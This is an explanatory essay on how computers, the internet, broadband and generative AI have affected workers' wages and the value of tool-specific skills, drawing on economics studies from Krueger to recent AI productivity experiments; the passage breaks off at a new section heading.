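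In a later paper, *Do We Need Computer Skills to Use a Computer?*, Borghans and ter Weel (2006) found an exception. Computer skill did pay for people who used computers in the most sophisticated ways. This seems sensible, because few people can do such work and it takes a long time to learn. Among everyone else, good users may have performed better than bad ones, but they earned hardly any more for it.

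### The end of the pencil premium

In *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, Spitz-Oener (2007) repeated the pencil test with the 1998/99 round of the German survey. This time, pencil users earned about 6% more on average, but the difference fell to an insignificant 2% once she adjusted for their personal characteristics and the tasks in their jobs. Computer users still earned 12% more after the same adjustments, and about 8% more after she also adjusted for detailed occupation and the employer's size, performance and industry.

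The result seems to favour Krueger, since the premium for pencils, which nobody believed raised pay, had disappeared while the premium for computers remained. But Spitz-Oener's account of why the pencil premium disappeared weakens that argument. In 1979 pencil users and computer users had much the same jobs, as office workers, technicians and sales clerks. By 1998/99, computer users still had those jobs, but pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians, masons or nurses. In her sample 92% of workers used a pencil, compared with 66% in DiNardo and Pischke's last survey, though the samples differ somewhat. Pencil use no longer distinguished people in well-paid office jobs from other workers, while computer use still did. The computer premium might therefore have reflected the jobs that computer users held, as the pencil premium had earlier.

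Spitz-Oener prefers another explanation, which she calls speculative. Computers took over routine tasks, and the people who used them spent more time on analysis and on dealing with other people, which employers pay more for. Autor and Thompson later gave a similar explanation for the rise in accounting clerks' pay. If Spitz-Oener is right, computers raised some people's pay by changing the work they did, rather than because employers paid more for computer skills.

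It also means that computers could have increased inequality even if workers earned no premium for using them. It is less clear that they did so in the 1980s. Handel points out that nearly half of the rise in American wage inequality from 1979 to 1993 came between 1981 and 1983, before most workers had a computer.

Spitz-Oener writes that research on whether computer use raises pay more or less stopped after DiNardo and Pischke's 1997 journal article. Most economists took its finding that workers who used pencils also earned more to show that the computer premium was spurious, which was more than DiNardo and Pischke had claimed. Studies that followed the same workers over time suggest that the average effect was positive but small, perhaps 2 to 4%, and that graduates and managers got most of it. There is very little sign that employers paid extra for ordinary computer skills, as opposed to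 having a computer at work.

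## Did the internet raise the pay of those who used it well?

In 2000 the state of Illinois passed an "Eliminate the Digital Divide" Act, which stated as fact that people who had mastered the new technology had better job prospects and a higher standard of living. The sociologists DiMaggio and Bonikowski (2008) quote the act in *Make Money Surfing the Web?* as an example of a belief that almost nobody had tested. Economists had argued for years about computers and pay, but few had studied the internet. Most of those few compared users with non-users at a single moment, so their results are open to the same objection as the pencil findings.

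### The same workers a year later

DiMaggio and Bonikowski used the Current Population Survey, as Krueger had, but followed the same people over time. They studied 9,446 workers who answered questions about their internet use in August 2000 and September 2001, and whose pay the survey recorded each autumn. By 2001, 70% of these workers used the internet somewhere and 45% used it at work.

They then compared internet users' pay in 2001 with that of non-users who had earned the same in 2000 and were similar in education, age, occupation, industry and several other ways. A typical worker who had been online in both years earned 96 cents an hour (nearly 7%) more than a similar non-user. One who had started using the internet between the two surveys earned 58 cents an hour more.

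Pay also varied with where people used the internet. Those who used it both at home and at work earned $1.40 an hour more than non-users, those who used it only at work earned 88 cents more, and those who used it only at home earned 52 cents more. The last figure is the most interesting because employers decide who gets the internet at work but not who has it at home. It is hard to explain if the internet raises pay only by making people more productive at work.

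DiMaggio and Bonikowski proposed three ways in which the internet might raise someone's pay:

- **Skill.** People who can find information and communicate online may do their jobs better. This skill took time to learn, and one psychological study concluded that most people needed at least two years to become competent at finding things.
- **Information about jobs.** Users hear of more openings. DiMaggio interviewed a sales representative who got a better job because an acquaintance he hadn't seen in years came across his résumé on an employment site.
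- **Signalling.** Around 2000, being online made a person look capable and up to date. In an experiment with invented résumés, applicants who listed an email address got more calls for interviews than similar applicants who didn't.

Only the first of these clearly rewards people for using the internet well, since posting a résumé or setting up an email address takes very little skill. DiMaggio and Bonikowski suspected that skill was the most important of the three, which fits their finding that experienced users gained more than new ones. But they couldn't tell who had changed jobs between the surveys, so they couldn't directly separate a raise for good work from a raise for finding a better employer.

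### How much of the raise was real?

Holding earlier pay constant deals with selection only if the survey recorded earlier pay correctly. Suppose internet users all earn $20 an hour, non-users all earn $10, and nobody gets a raise. In 2000, the survey mistakenly records one user and one non-user at $15 each. The next year it records both correctly. The user seems to have gained $5 and the non-user seems to have lost $5, although neither one's pay has changed.

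This could be a serious problem here, because the Census Bureau had filled in missing earnings with estimates for 43% of the workers in at least one of the two years. DiMaggio and Bonikowski made some allowance for these estimates in their main results. They also tried another method, which compares the growth in people's pay directly. In the example it would give the right answer on average, since the errors would cancel out within each group. The differences from non-users shrank a great deal:

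| Internet use in 2000 and 2001 | Pay difference, holding 2000 pay constant | Difference in pay growth |
|---|---|---|
| Both years | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Started by 2001 | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Stopped by 2001 | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| At home and at work | 11.5% | 3.2% |
| Only at work | 7.0% | 2.2% (not significant) |
| Only at home | 4.2% | 2.5% |

(The first three rows and the last three divide up the same workers in different ways. The first column differs a little from the figures above because it leaves out the allowance for estimated earnings.)

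In the second column, how people used the internet hardly seems to matter. Those who stopped did about as well as those who carried on, and those who used it only at home did about as well as those who used it at work. If employers were paying for skill, we would expect bigger differences. The figures fit better with the idea that people who had ever gone online were the sort whose pay was rising anyway. However, the margins of error are wide and could hide real differences between the groups. Some of the people recorded as having stopped may never have done so, because another member of the household often answered for the worker. Such mistakes probably also made the overall premium look smaller than it was.

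DiMaggio and Bonikowski take the smaller estimates seriously but don't prefer them. One of their objections is that this method treats someone with a PhD and a high-school dropout alike if neither gained any education that year. But education keeps raising people's pay throughout their careers, and 93% of workers with advanced degrees were online, compared with 24% of those who hadn't finished high school. Ignoring education should therefore make the internet look more valuable than it was, so even 2 to 3% might be too high.

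The larger estimates also imply that internet users' pay grew suspiciously fast, by 6 or 7% a year more than non-users' pay. DiMaggio and Bonikowski cite two earlier studies that put the pay premium for using the internet at work at 13.5% in 1998 and 14% in 2001. If users were gaining that quickly, it is odd that the premium barely moved in three years, although a steady arrival of lower-paid new users could have held it down.

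Once DiMaggio and Bonikowski allowed for internet use, using a computer made no difference to pay. They conclude that being connected had become the valuable part of having a computer. Alternatively, computers, which 78% of these workers used by 2001, may have become too common to indicate a well-paid job, and internet use may have become the better indicator.

They didn't expect the internet premium to last in any case. The skill would spread, and the internet would stop being impressive. (They pass on a prediction that résumés might soon mention being a "level 60 tauren shaman in World of Warcraft", and that the savviest employers would understand.)

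### Using the web to get ahead

Using the internet only for music probably does little for someone's career. In *Digital Inequality*, Hargittai and Hinnant (2008) examined what 270 Americans aged 18 to 26 did on the web. They focused on "capital-enhancing" activities, which are likely to improve a person's prospects, such as looking into careers or financial services. Young adults with more education and from better-off families did more of these things, although almost everyone their age was online.

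Skill with the web helped to explain the difference. Better-educated people tended to be more skilled, and more skilled people used the web in more of these ways. Being good at the web may therefore help people indirectly, since a skilled user may hear about a training course or a job that a less skilled user never thinks to look for. But the survey covered activities rather than earnings, so it can't show whether anyone's prospects improved. Using the web in these ways could also have made people more skilled, since those who often look up jobs and loans get more practice at searching.

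### Broadband reaches Norway

Selection would be easier to rule out if something other than ability or ambition decided who got the internet. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, found a case close to this in Norway. The government wanted broadband everywhere at a uniform price, but it had limited money and the country is large, mountainous and full of fjords, so the network reached different municipalities at different times, mostly between 2001 and 2007.

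Their method compares changes in pay between places. Suppose, to take an invented case, that one town gets broadband in 2002 and another in 2005. Between 2001 and 2004, graduates' pay rises 5% in the first town and 3% in the second. It doesn't matter if pay was always higher in one of the towns, because we are comparing growth. National pay rises affect both towns equally, so they drop out as well. That leaves two percentage points to attribute to broadband. With 428 municipalities and seven years of data, the equation is roughly:

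ln W = a + bZ + M + T + Xβ + ε

W is a worker's hourly wage, and Z is the share of households in the municipality that could get broadband that year. M stands for everything about the municipality that stays the same from year to year, T for everything that affected the whole country that year, and X for the worker's sex, experience and industry. The main result is b, the effect on log pay of going from no broadband to full availability. Akerman and colleagues estimated a and b separately for workers with and without a college degree.

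Z measures whether broadband is available in a worker's municipality, regardless of whether the worker uses it. The result therefore can't be biased by more capable people choosing to go online, or by employers connecting their best staff first. Among firms, those with more graduates and more computers did take up broadband soonest, so a simple comparison of firms with and without it would have been misleading.

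The design could still fail if broadband came first to places where graduates' pay was about to rise anyway. Akerman and colleagues found that the timing of broadband's arrival was unrelated to earlier growth in wages or employment, or to the mix of industries. More urban places did get broadband sooner until 2002, but the results held when the researchers excluded Oslo and the other big cities, and when they allowed each municipality to have its own trend.

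Full broadband availability raised the hourly pay of college graduates by about 1.8% and their employment rate by about two percentage points. It lowered the pay of people who hadn't finished high school by about 1.1%, and made no significant difference to the pay of high school graduates without a college degree. These are averages over all workers, including those whose employers never got broadband, so the effect at firms that got it was probably larger. Firms without broadband could already use dial-up, so the comparison is between fast and slow internet.

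Akerman and colleagues estimate that when broadband made an extra graduate's work worth more to a firm, only about 20% of the increase went into wages, at least in the short run. If an hour of a graduate's work became worth $5 more, the graduate would get about $1 of it. This is some of the best evidence that a new tool can raise people's productivity much more than their pay.

The internet's effect on pay depended on the kind of work people did as well as on whether they had a degree. Akerman and colleagues scored occupations on how much they involve abstract tasks, such as solving unfamiliar problems, and routine tasks, which follow set rules. They compared workers a quarter of the way from the top of each scale with workers a quarter of the way from the bottom. When broadband availability rose by ten percentage points, workers with more abstract jobs gained about 0.9% in pay relative to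 those with less abstract jobs, while workers with more routine jobs lost about 0.2% relative to those with less routine jobs. Accounting for education hardly changed these figures.

### The 163 American counties

Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, found that business investment in the internet was associated with substantial wage growth only in the 6% of US counties that were already rich, well educated and populous, and had many firms in industries that relied on information technology. Many people in the 1990s had expected almost the opposite, that the internet would help remote places most by giving them cheap access to distant customers and suppliers.

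In an earlier version of the paper, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009) combined county wages for 1995 and 2000 with data on nearly 87,000 businesses that had over 100 employees. They counted a business as using "advanced" internet if it had at least two applications such as online purchasing, customer service or technical support. These were often large projects that changed how the company worked, and they needed skilled staff to install and run.

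In the 163 counties with a large, educated population, high incomes and the right industries, average wages grew by 28.6% over the five years, and advanced internet accounted for 6.5 percentage points of that. In the other 2,580 counties, wages grew by 20.5%, and advanced internet accounted for 0.2 points. An educated population was not enough by itself to produce the larger gain from the internet.

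Greenstein's explanation in CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012) was that prosperous cities had sophisticated companies that knew what to do with the technology. For them, "It was enhancing the stuff they were already doing". Something similar happened to the accountant whose clients started asking for models of whole factories.

Basic internet use, meaning email and web browsing, had no relation to wage growth. This is only limited evidence that being good at searching didn't raise pay, because nearly every large business had basic internet by 2000. As Forman and colleagues point out, it is hard to measure the benefit of something when almost everyone has it.

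Selection is more of a worry here than in Norway, because nobody rationed the internet to American companies, and firms in booming cities may have had more money to spend on it. Forman and colleagues found that wages in the 163 counties began in 1996 to pull ahead in line with internet investment. That was just after businesses began to take the internet seriously, which makes long-standing advantages an unlikely explanation. The timing doesn't rule out something else that began at about the same time, such as the boom in technology shares. They also used differences in local telecommunications costs to isolate investment that had little to do with how well the county was doing, which helps somewhat. But they had no figures on how the gains were divided within a county, so they can't say whether programmers there gained more than cleaners.

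### Web skill or the rest of the job?

None of these researchers compared the pay of good and bad searchers. DiMaggio and Bonikowski knew who was online, Akerman and colleagues knew where broadband was available, and Forman and colleagues knew what companies had installed. So we have to infer whether the gains went to people who were good at using the web or to people whose other knowledge the web made more valuable.

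Being bad at searching could have kept the least educated Norwegians from gaining much from broadband, but it doesn't obviously explain why they ended up worse off than before it came. Their losses make more sense if firms used broadband to automate some of their routine work. The gains for people in abstract jobs fit this explanation too, since broadband would have given analysts and managers more to work with while making some clerical work unnecessary. Autor and Thompson found something similar for accounting clerks and inventory clerks.

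Evidence from American counties supports the same conclusion. Most of the measurable wage gain went to places with companies that could reorganise their work around the internet, which no individual employee could do by being better at searching. If skill with the web had been enough, skilled users in small towns should have prospered too, since they could reach the same websites. They may have done so, but in numbers too small to affect a county's average wage.

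There is one difficulty with this reading. People with more education also did better on all four types of internet skill that van Deursen and van Dijk tested. Norwegian graduates may therefore have gained partly because they were better at using the web, and the same could be true of people in abstract jobs. The data can't separate these explanations, because nobody tested how well the workers could search. (People who built websites for a living are a different case, since employers clearly did pay developers who knew Flash, a program for making animated web pages.)

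To settle the question, someone would have had to time people on search tasks, as Hargittai did in New Jersey, and then follow the pay of fast and slow searchers with similar education in the same occupation. Around 2001, searchers differed enough to make this worthwhile. If the fast searchers' pay had grown no faster than the slow ones', there would have been little reason to think employers were paying for search skill, however much time it saved.

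## What decides how long a skill with a tool keeps its value?

Even if employers paid fast searchers more in 2001, the extra pay might have lasted one year or twenty. A skill can lose its value when the tool makes it unnecessary, as search engines did with most uses of query operators. The extra pay can also disappear as more people learn the skill. Sometimes people switch to a different tool, and knowing the old one's menus becomes useless. But a better tool can make the knowledge people use alongside it more valuable, as it did for accountants whose clients began asking for models of whole factories.

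### When the tool improves

Suppose two people use the same tool for the same task. The skilled user produces 130 units a week and the unskilled user produces 100. Each year, a new version adds 3 units to the skilled user's weekly output and 10 to the unskilled user's, because it mostly automates things the skilled user was already doing. The gap starts at 30 units and shrinks by 7 a year, so it closes after about 4.3 years.

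Now suppose that each new version instead makes everyone 10% more productive.

| Year | Tool adds 3 and 10: skilled | Unskilled | Gap | Tool multiplies both by 1.1: skilled | Unskilled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 100 | 30 | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| 1 | 133 | 110 | 23 | 143 | 110 | 33 |
| 2 | 136 | 120 | 16 | 157 | 121 | 36 |
| 3 | 139 | 130 | 9 | 173 | 133 | 40 |
| 4 | 142 | 140 | 2 | 190 | 146 | 44 |

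When the tool adds 3 to the skilled user's output and 10 to the unskilled user's, the skilled user forgets nothing and produces more every year, but her advantage still almost disappears. She may lose her pay premium even sooner. Doctors, for example, stopped asking librarians to search for them while the librarians were still better at it. In practice, the tool would probably absorb skills more slowly as fewer easy ones remained.

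When the tool multiplies both outputs, the gap grows from 30 units to 44, but the skilled user still produces 30% more. If a unit is worth $10 to the employer, her advantage grows from $300 a week to about $440. Two researchers could disagree about whether the gap had widened if one measured it in units and the other as a percentage.

Which pattern is more realistic depends on where the 30 units come from. Say 20 come from tricks with the tool and 10 from knowing the trade. A new version then does the tricks for everybody and doubles everyone's output. The unskilled user goes from 100 to 240 and the skilled user from 130 to 260. The gap falls from 30 units to 20, all of it due to knowledge of the trade, which now adds twice as much output.

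Althoff and Reichardt (2026) built a model of the labour market in which AI can augment, automate or simplify tasks. In every scenario they tried, from slow to rapid AI progress, AI narrowed wage inequality, mainly by simplifying tasks. Simplification is close to absorption, since it lowers the skill a task requires. But they forecast this result with a model and did not observe it in people's pay.

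### When more people learn the skill

To get from output to pay, we need to know how many people have the skill and how much employers want it. The economists Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy used a formula for this in 1992 to explain changes in American wages. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, write it as:

ln(wₛ / wᵤ) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(Lₛ / Lᵤ)]

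- wₛ is the wage of skilled workers and wᵤ is the wage of unskilled workers, so the left-hand side is the pay premium, expressed as a natural logarithm (ln).
- Lₛ and Lᵤ are the amounts of skilled and unskilled labour, so ln(Lₛ / Lᵤ) is the relative supply of skill.
- D is the relative demand for skill, which rises when new technology makes employers want more skilled workers for each unskilled one.
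- σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily employers can use one group in place of the other.

Economists give changes in these quantities in *log points*, which are hundredths of a logarithm. For small changes, a log point is about 1%.

Suppose the relative supply of skill rises by 20 log points (about 22%), relative demand stays the same and σ is 1.6. The premium falls by 20 ÷ 1.6 = 12.5 log points. If skilled workers earned $30 an hour and unskilled workers $20, the ratio of their wages falls from 1.5 to about 1.32. With unskilled pay still at $20, skilled pay drops to about $26.50. To keep it at $30, relative demand would also have had to rise by 20 log points.

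With a σ of 4, the same rise in supply would lower the premium by only 5 log points. Employers who can easily use either group will hire the extra skilled workers at slightly lower pay.

The formula treats supply as given, but people learn skills partly because they pay. A fall in the premium from 50% to 3%, about what it cost to train Ruth in Nadia's method, is a fall of about 38 log points. With σ at 1.6, relative supply would have to rise by about 60 log points, or 82%, to cause it. If ten workers in every 100 had the skill at first, another seven would have to learn it. A σ of 1.6 is realistic for comparing graduates with other workers, but it could be much higher for skill with a single tool, and then more people would have to learn. Seven people in 100 could learn a week-long method within months, but getting seven more in 100 through university would take many years.

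The formula also shows how absorption affects pay. In a draft of the paper, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2019) spell out what D consists of:

D = σ ln(α / (1 − α)) + (σ − 1) ln(a / b)

Here α is the share of work activities that goes to skilled workers, and a and b are the productivity that technology gives skilled and unskilled workers. If a tool raises b by 10 log points and changes nothing else, D falls by 6 log points when σ is 1.6, and the premium falls by 6 ÷ 1.6 = 3.75 log points. The pay gap narrows by much less than the performance gap because the two groups do partly different work, and more output from one makes the other's work more useful. If they did nearly identical work, σ would be very high and the premium would fall by almost the full 10 log points.

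### Why education kept its premium

For over a century, American employers have paid graduates more than other workers, even though the number of graduates has grown enormously. In *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, a talk to central bankers, Katz (2025) explained this as a race between the demand for educated workers and their supply. The figures below, from Autor and colleagues, compare workers who have a college education with those who have at most a high-school education. Workers with some college are split equally between the two groups. The figures are in log points a year and use σ = 1.62.

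| Period | Relative demand | Relative supply | College premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | +1.66 | +2.57 | −0.56 |
| 1939–1959 | +1.80 | +2.63 | −0.51 |
| 1959–1979 | +3.63 | +3.51 | +0.07 |
| 1979–1999 | +4.21 | +2.28 | +1.19 |
| 1999–2017 | +2.28 | +1.96 | +0.20 |

From 1979 to 1999, for example, demand grew 1.93 log points a year faster than supply. Dividing that by 1.62 gives the premium's rise of 1.19 log points a year.

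Supply grew in every period, and before 1959 it grew fast enough to push the premium down. From 1959 to 1979 supply and demand both grew faster, and the premium hardly changed. Supply growth slowed only after 1979. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling than those born in 1876, a gain of nearly 0.8 years per decade. For people born between 1951 and 1993, Katz puts the gain at 0.27 years per decade. Autor and colleagues estimate that slower supply growth explains 62% of the difference between the premium's slight fall from 1939 to 1979 and its rise afterwards. In Katz's slides for the talk, which use newer data, the share is about three quarters.

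Schooling also kept its value because it wasn't specific to one technology. According to the slides, factories made many artisans' skills less valuable but needed more people with a high-school education. Computers then took over much of those people's routine clerical and production work and raised the demand for college graduates. So demand for education kept rising, but the level of education that paid best changed. High-school graduates were an elite in the early twentieth century. High schools spread quickly after about 1910, and the wage premium for attending one fell sharply between 1914 and 1960, so here too supply responded to demand, but it took decades.

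One weakness of this account is that nobody measured demand. The demand column contains whatever values make the formula match the wages, so it also includes the effects of anything the formula leaves out, such as weaker unions or a lower minimum wage. Autor and colleagues argue that technology was the main cause, partly because individual firms and industries hired more graduates even as graduates became more expensive.

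The formula has also been less accurate recently, as it predicts that the college premium should have kept rising after about 2015, but the premium has been flat since then. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* reports research by Bengali, Valletta and Zhao suggesting that employers now find it easier to replace graduates with other workers. If so, σ has risen, and 1.6 may be too low even for education.

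### What happened to Flash developers

Education is a very general skill that takes years to acquire. Using Adobe Flash was a more specific skill, but it also took months or even years to learn, partly because Flash had its own programming language. Developers used Flash to make games, advertisements and other interactive features for websites. In April 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter announcing that iPhones and iPads would not support Flash.

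In *The death of a technical skill*, Horton and Tambe (2025) studied what happened to Flash developers on a website where employers hire freelancers. The site was Upwork, then called oDesk, according to the Upjohn Institute's description of the research grant, *The Effect of Demand Shocks on Human Capital Acquisition Strategies* (2016). Most of the details are in an earlier draft, Horton and Tambe (2020).

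The number of new jobs requiring Flash fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, but hourly wages stayed level. Each job attracted about as many applicants as before, and employers had no more success in filling them. Developers left so quickly that those who still did Flash work got more of it, and their average hours rose from about 40 a month to nearly 60.

Average pay could have stayed level despite pay cuts if only the best developers had stayed. Horton and Tambe therefore followed about 1,400 people who had worked with Flash before the letter, and compared them with a similar number of other freelancers whose pay, experience and hours had been similar before it. Relative to the others, the Flash group's hourly pay over all their work didn't fall. Their hours fell by about 10% on average, and by about 20% for someone who had worked only with Flash, though these estimates are imprecise.

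#### Why the wage held up

The published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* treats what people expect to learn on a job as part of their pay. In a simplified version of the draft's model, experienced developers earn $25 an hour in any skill, and beginners, who produce 80% as much, earn $20. A beginner in a skill with a future earns $20 this year and $25 next year, while a beginner in Flash has to start again in another skill next year and earns $20 in both years.

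Choosing Flash therefore costs a beginner $5 an hour next year. If she values next year's money at 90% of this year's, that loss is worth $4.50 now, so she will only choose Flash if it pays beginners at least $24.50. Employers who still need Flash work have to pay extra to make up for the lost experience, which can keep wages steady or even raise them while demand falls. If demand falls so far that no beginners enter, the wage for experienced developers can drop, but only to the $20 they could earn as beginners elsewhere.

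A steady hourly wage doesn't mean that a skill has kept its value. There was far less Flash work, and part of the wage may have compensated developers for learning something with no future. One developer in a survey of 186 recalled making good money before Steve Jobs's letter and blamed him for the change.

#### Who moved easily

Younger developers generally did well, and may have earned slightly more per hour than similar freelancers who had never used Flash. Developers who already knew HTML5, one of the technologies that replaced Flash, worked more hours after the letter. Those who knew the programming languages C++ or Java earned more per hour than Flash developers who didn't.

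Older developers did worse. Among the third who had left school longest ago, both hourly pay and hours fell. Developers whose listed skills were mostly Adobe products kept their hourly pay but lost hours. Experience with Flash helped people earn more in other work, but not as much as experience in that work did.

Staying with Flash may have been a sensible choice for older developers, because someone with five years left to work has less time to benefit from learning a new skill than someone with 30. Their choice therefore doesn't show that they couldn't learn. Developers' bids fit this explanation. Younger developers asked for more money for Flash jobs than for other jobs, as the model predicts for people who care about the future value of their experience, while older developers asked for about the same for both.

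Moving to a new skill was also expensive. In the survey, over 60% of developers said that learning new skills had been an important part of their response, compared with about 35% for relying on skills they already had. They mostly learned on the job and from online forums rather than in classes. When starting out with a new skill, they said they bid about 40% below the market rate on average, which is a lot to give up for someone with no savings.

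Switching skills is probably easier in freelance programming than in most other work. Projects are short, so a developer can learn on a small job without leaving an employer, and many other skills are similar to Flash. MIT IDE's *The Case for Technological Reskilling* (2020) cites earlier research that found earnings losses of 15% or more after mass layoffs and plant closings.

#### Being one of the last

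A skill can become scarcer after its tool goes out of fashion. MIT IDE gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language whose users may still be well paid. In slides on technology and skills, Agrawal, Kim and Tambe predict that employers will have the most trouble finding suitable workers when a technology is either new or obsolete. In between, workers and employers have had time to adjust. But scarcity only helps the remaining experts if somebody still needs the tool. Banks and governments can't easily abandon a COBOL system they depend on, whereas few people need an old version of a chatbot.

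### Skills specific to one generation of technology

In *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology*, Chari and Hopenhayn (1991) modelled an economy in which each generation of technology needs its own skills. In their model, a new technology reaches its widest use some time after it appears. People who are good at the old one have a reason to keep using it, because switching would make them beginners again.

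When technology changes faster in this model, skilled workers move towards its newer generations. The newest skills pay more, but pay rises less with age. For a tool that changes every few months, the model predicts that most skilled users will work with recent versions, that knowing the latest one will pay well briefly, and that years of experience with earlier versions will count for little.

Frequent change in a tool also gives people less reason to learn any version thoroughly. Suppose it takes 40 hours to master a tool's quirks, and doing so saves two hours a week. The user recovers the time after 20 weeks. If the quirks last for three years, she saves about 270 hours overall, but if a new version replaces them after three months, she loses about 14. In that second case, she would do better to spend an hour on the few tricks that help most and ignore the rest.

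These predictions depend on how much knowledge carries over from one technology to the next. Chari and Hopenhayn assume that each technology requires its own skills, but spreadsheet users took most of what they knew from VisiCalc to Lotus to Excel. The same habits can keep working even when a tool gets a new version every few months.

### Starting high and losing ground

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, measured how quickly jobs change by comparing American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it was absent in 2007 or had become at least 20 times as frequent by 2019. For the same occupation at the same employer in the same city, about 29% of the 2019 advertisements asked for at least one new skill. The share was 47% for computer and mathematical jobs and under 20% for jobs in education and law. Skills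 also disappeared fastest in computing, where about 16% of the 2007 advertisements asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Specific software accounted for about a third of all the changes.

People with degrees in computer science, engineering and business earn much more than other graduates when they start work, but their lead shrinks quickly. In an earlier version of the paper, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, the premium for applied science and technology degrees fell by more than half in the first ten years. These graduates' pay still rises, but more slowly than everyone else's, and their degrees still pay well over a career. The relative pay of graduates in pure science and mathematics doesn't decline in the same way, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy.

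Deming and Noray explain this as a race between learning on the job and obsolescence. If a tenth of a job's tasks, chosen at random, change every year, someone who has done the job for five years has, on average, a little under four years' practice at each current task. After 20 years, the average is about eight. If half of the tasks change every year, the average is about one year for both workers, so the extra 15 years in the job give the veteran almost no more practice at its current tasks.

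For a tool that changes every few months, this predicts that newcomers will catch up with experienced users quickly and that much of the learning will only maintain people's level of skill. Current skills may still pay well while few people have them. But the fastest learners may not stay. In Deming and Noray's data, people who scored well on an aptitude test were more likely than others to work in science and technology at 24, but no more likely by 40. Deming and Noray attribute this to fast learners gaining more in careers where their learning builds up.

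People who choose computing may differ from those who choose history in ways that affect how their pay grows, which could explain part of the slower growth. But Deming and Noray found the same pattern when they accounted for academic ability, and in data from the 1980s, when computers were also changing technical jobs quickly. This makes obsolescence a convincing explanation, though it may not be the only one.

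### Adapting as a skill in itself

In 1975, the economist Theodore Schultz wrote about a skill that gains value when things change, the ability to deal with disequilibria. In economics, a *disequilibrium* is a situation in which people haven't yet adjusted to something new, so some of them could do better by acting differently. *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974), an earlier version of Schultz's work, presents schooling as valuable partly because it helps people notice such opportunities and act on them. *The Economics of Education in a World of Change* notes that Schultz was especially interested in small entrepreneurs, rather than the heroic founders of new industries.

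Where farming methods haven't changed for generations, farmers already know what works, so being able to read the results of a seed trial is of little use. When new seeds appear every few years, a farmer who can judge them may switch to better ones a season or two before the neighbours. Schooling does seem to raise farmers' incomes more where agriculture is modernising.

Schultz's argument gives the most hopeful prediction for a tool that changes every few months. Suppose a worker always figures out a new version a month before her colleagues, and each month's lead is worth $500. Over five years, she gains $500 if only one new version comes out, and $10,000 if one comes out every three months. Her colleagues catch up every time, but she gains a new advantage with each version. Someone who had only memorised the old version's commands would lose from the same changes.

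It is hard to show that adaptability is a separate skill. If we call people adaptable because they did well after a change, saying that adaptability helped them explains nothing. The Flash developers who adjusted best were younger, which gave them more time to benefit from retraining, or already knew other technologies, which left them less to learn. Either advantage could explain their success without any special talent for adapting.

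A better test would compare people with general and specific training before and after a change in the skills they need. Deming and Noray cite research that does something like this across countries. Where schools emphasise vocational training and apprenticeships, unemployment is lower among young people but higher later in life. We would expect this if specific skills are useful early and general education helps people replace them, although countries with different schools also differ in many other ways.

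## Does AI narrow or widen the gap between stronger and weaker workers?

A tool *levels* when weaker workers gain more from it than stronger ones, which shrinks the performance gap between them. It *widens* when stronger workers gain more. Broadband, for example, seems to have widened the pay gap in Norway. To find out whether AI levels or widens, researchers measure how good people are at their work before they have it, give it to some of them, preferably at random, and compare the gains of stronger and weaker workers. In these studies, skill means skill at the work itself, such as diagnosing a customer's problem, not skill at using AI.

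### An email from the boss

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, measured skill by education. In late 2025, they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business in trouble, such as a café. Participants had to identify the problem from an attached report and propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that already had the report.

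The researchers compared the groups with this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁H + β₂A + β₃(H × A) + ε

Y is a person's score. H is 1 for people who had completed more than half of a university or similar course, and 0 for everyone else. A is 1 for people with access to the assistant. Scores are in *standard deviations*, which measure how spread out results are, calculated here from the less educated people who worked without AI.

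- β₁ is the gap between the two education groups without AI, which was 0.548.
- β₂ is what less educated people gained from AI, which was 1.242.
- β₃ is how much more or less the better educated gained. It was −0.408, so they gained 0.834.

AI reduced the gap between more and less educated people by about three quarters, from 0.548 to about 0.14. The remaining gap was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

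Even with AI, only about 13% of the less educated group and 21% of the more educated group scored close to the maximum, so the gap didn't close simply because everyone got full marks.

AI narrowed the education gap in people's answers more than the gap in their understanding. Most people who used the assistant asked it to write the reply, and 64% of them pasted its full text into their answer. Cruces and colleagues therefore took the AI away afterwards and asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than less educated people who hadn't, but 0.20 lower than more educated people who had.

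Among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent longer on the task did no better on it than those who rushed, but they did much better on the questions afterwards, by about 0.67 standard deviations. Nobody was assigned to take their time, so those who did may have been more conscientious to begin with.

### Novices in customer support

The best-known evidence that AI narrows the gap comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an early assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Cruces and colleagues put the gain at 30 to 34% for novices and less skilled agents, with little effect on the most experienced. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) reports that agents with two months'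 experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the company's best agents. It absorbed their skill, much like the search engine that Morris and White wanted to train on skilled searchers, but it absorbed knowledge of the job as well as tricks for using software. The best agents gained little because they would have said much of what it suggested anyway.

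Other early experiments gave similar results. Cruces and colleagues cite one in which ChatGPT helped 444 professionals write faster and better, with larger gains for the weaker writers. They also cite three field experiments in which a coding assistant helped 4,867 software developers complete 26% more tasks on average, and less experienced developers gained more.

### Alibaba's best agents did worse

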